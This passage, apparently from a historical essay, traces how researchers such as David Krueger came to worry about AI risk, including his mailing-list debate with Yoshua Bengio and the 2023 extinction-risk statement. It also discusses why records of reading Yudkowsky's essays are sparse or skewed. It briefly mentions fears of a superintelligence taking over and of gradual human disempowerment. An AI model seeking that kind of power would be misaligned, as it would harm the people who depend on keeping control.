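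Krueger thought that people "in some obscure corners of the internet" were making pretty good arguments about AI risk, but he was never quite convinced that a superintelligence would necessarily want to take over. He had already seen competition push people into working more than they wanted and buying things to show off, and he feared it could also push them into replacing themselves with AI. He later co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment", which develops a similar worry.

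When Krueger began a master's degree at Montreal in 2013, he wondered whether AI researchers had good reasons not to worry or were looking forward to being replaced. His fellow students looked at him as if he were crazy when he said over drinks that a superhuman AI would "eat the earth". He found that most researchers had not thought about the question. Karnofsky was reaching much the same conclusion in San Francisco at about the same time, which makes both accounts more credible.

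*Superintelligence* brought the argument into the open. Yoshua Bengio, one of Krueger's supervisors, blamed the fears on people reading too much science fiction. Krueger answered on their research group's mailing list, and the discussion ran to 66 replies, 21 of them his and 11 Bengio's. Krueger quoted a research agenda that drew on MIRI's work on corrigibility, and recommended interviews on LessWrong's wiki with AI researchers, including Legg, about the risks. He had come to his basic worry mostly on his own, but by then he was using material from Yudkowsky's circle to defend it.

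Bengio later changed his mind. In 2023 Krueger initiated a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which Bengio, Hinton and many other leading researchers signed. Krueger's emails from the time of the argument are better evidence than his later memories of what people said in person. He used to think he was the first person to go into AI research largely because he feared extinction. He has since learned that Owain Evans, who once supervised him as an intern, did so a couple of years earlier, and there may be others he doesn't know about.

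### Who leaves a record

Other readers kept their distance. One member of the effective altruism movement remembered that Yudkowsky was extremely insistent in the essays that AI mattered but said very little about what readers should do. The available ways to show belief in the essays seemed to be moving to Berkeley, blogging about ethics for life, or paying to be frozen after death. That reader became more comfortable with AI safety once the field offered more concrete work.

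Accounts like this are rarer than stories of conversion, because someone who reads a few essays and then goes into an unrelated career has little reason to write about it. Most people who describe their route to AI safety also do so on LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum, which attract people who have read Yudkowsky or at least know that other users have. An engineer at an AI company may have read the same posts in 2009 and never mentioned them in public.

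Some researchers may have had a reason to hide the connection. Karnofsky heard that people in machine learning avoided discussing AI risk because they were afraid of looking unserious. Tallinn said in 2018 that unemployment was still about the strangest effect of AI that people could discuss in a respectable setting. Now that AI risk is mainstream, people may instead exaggerate the connection, by claiming to have worried about the risk earlier than they did or by blaming Yudkowsky for the companies they dislike. Legg wrote his 2008 comments two years before DeepMind existed, so they don't have that problem.
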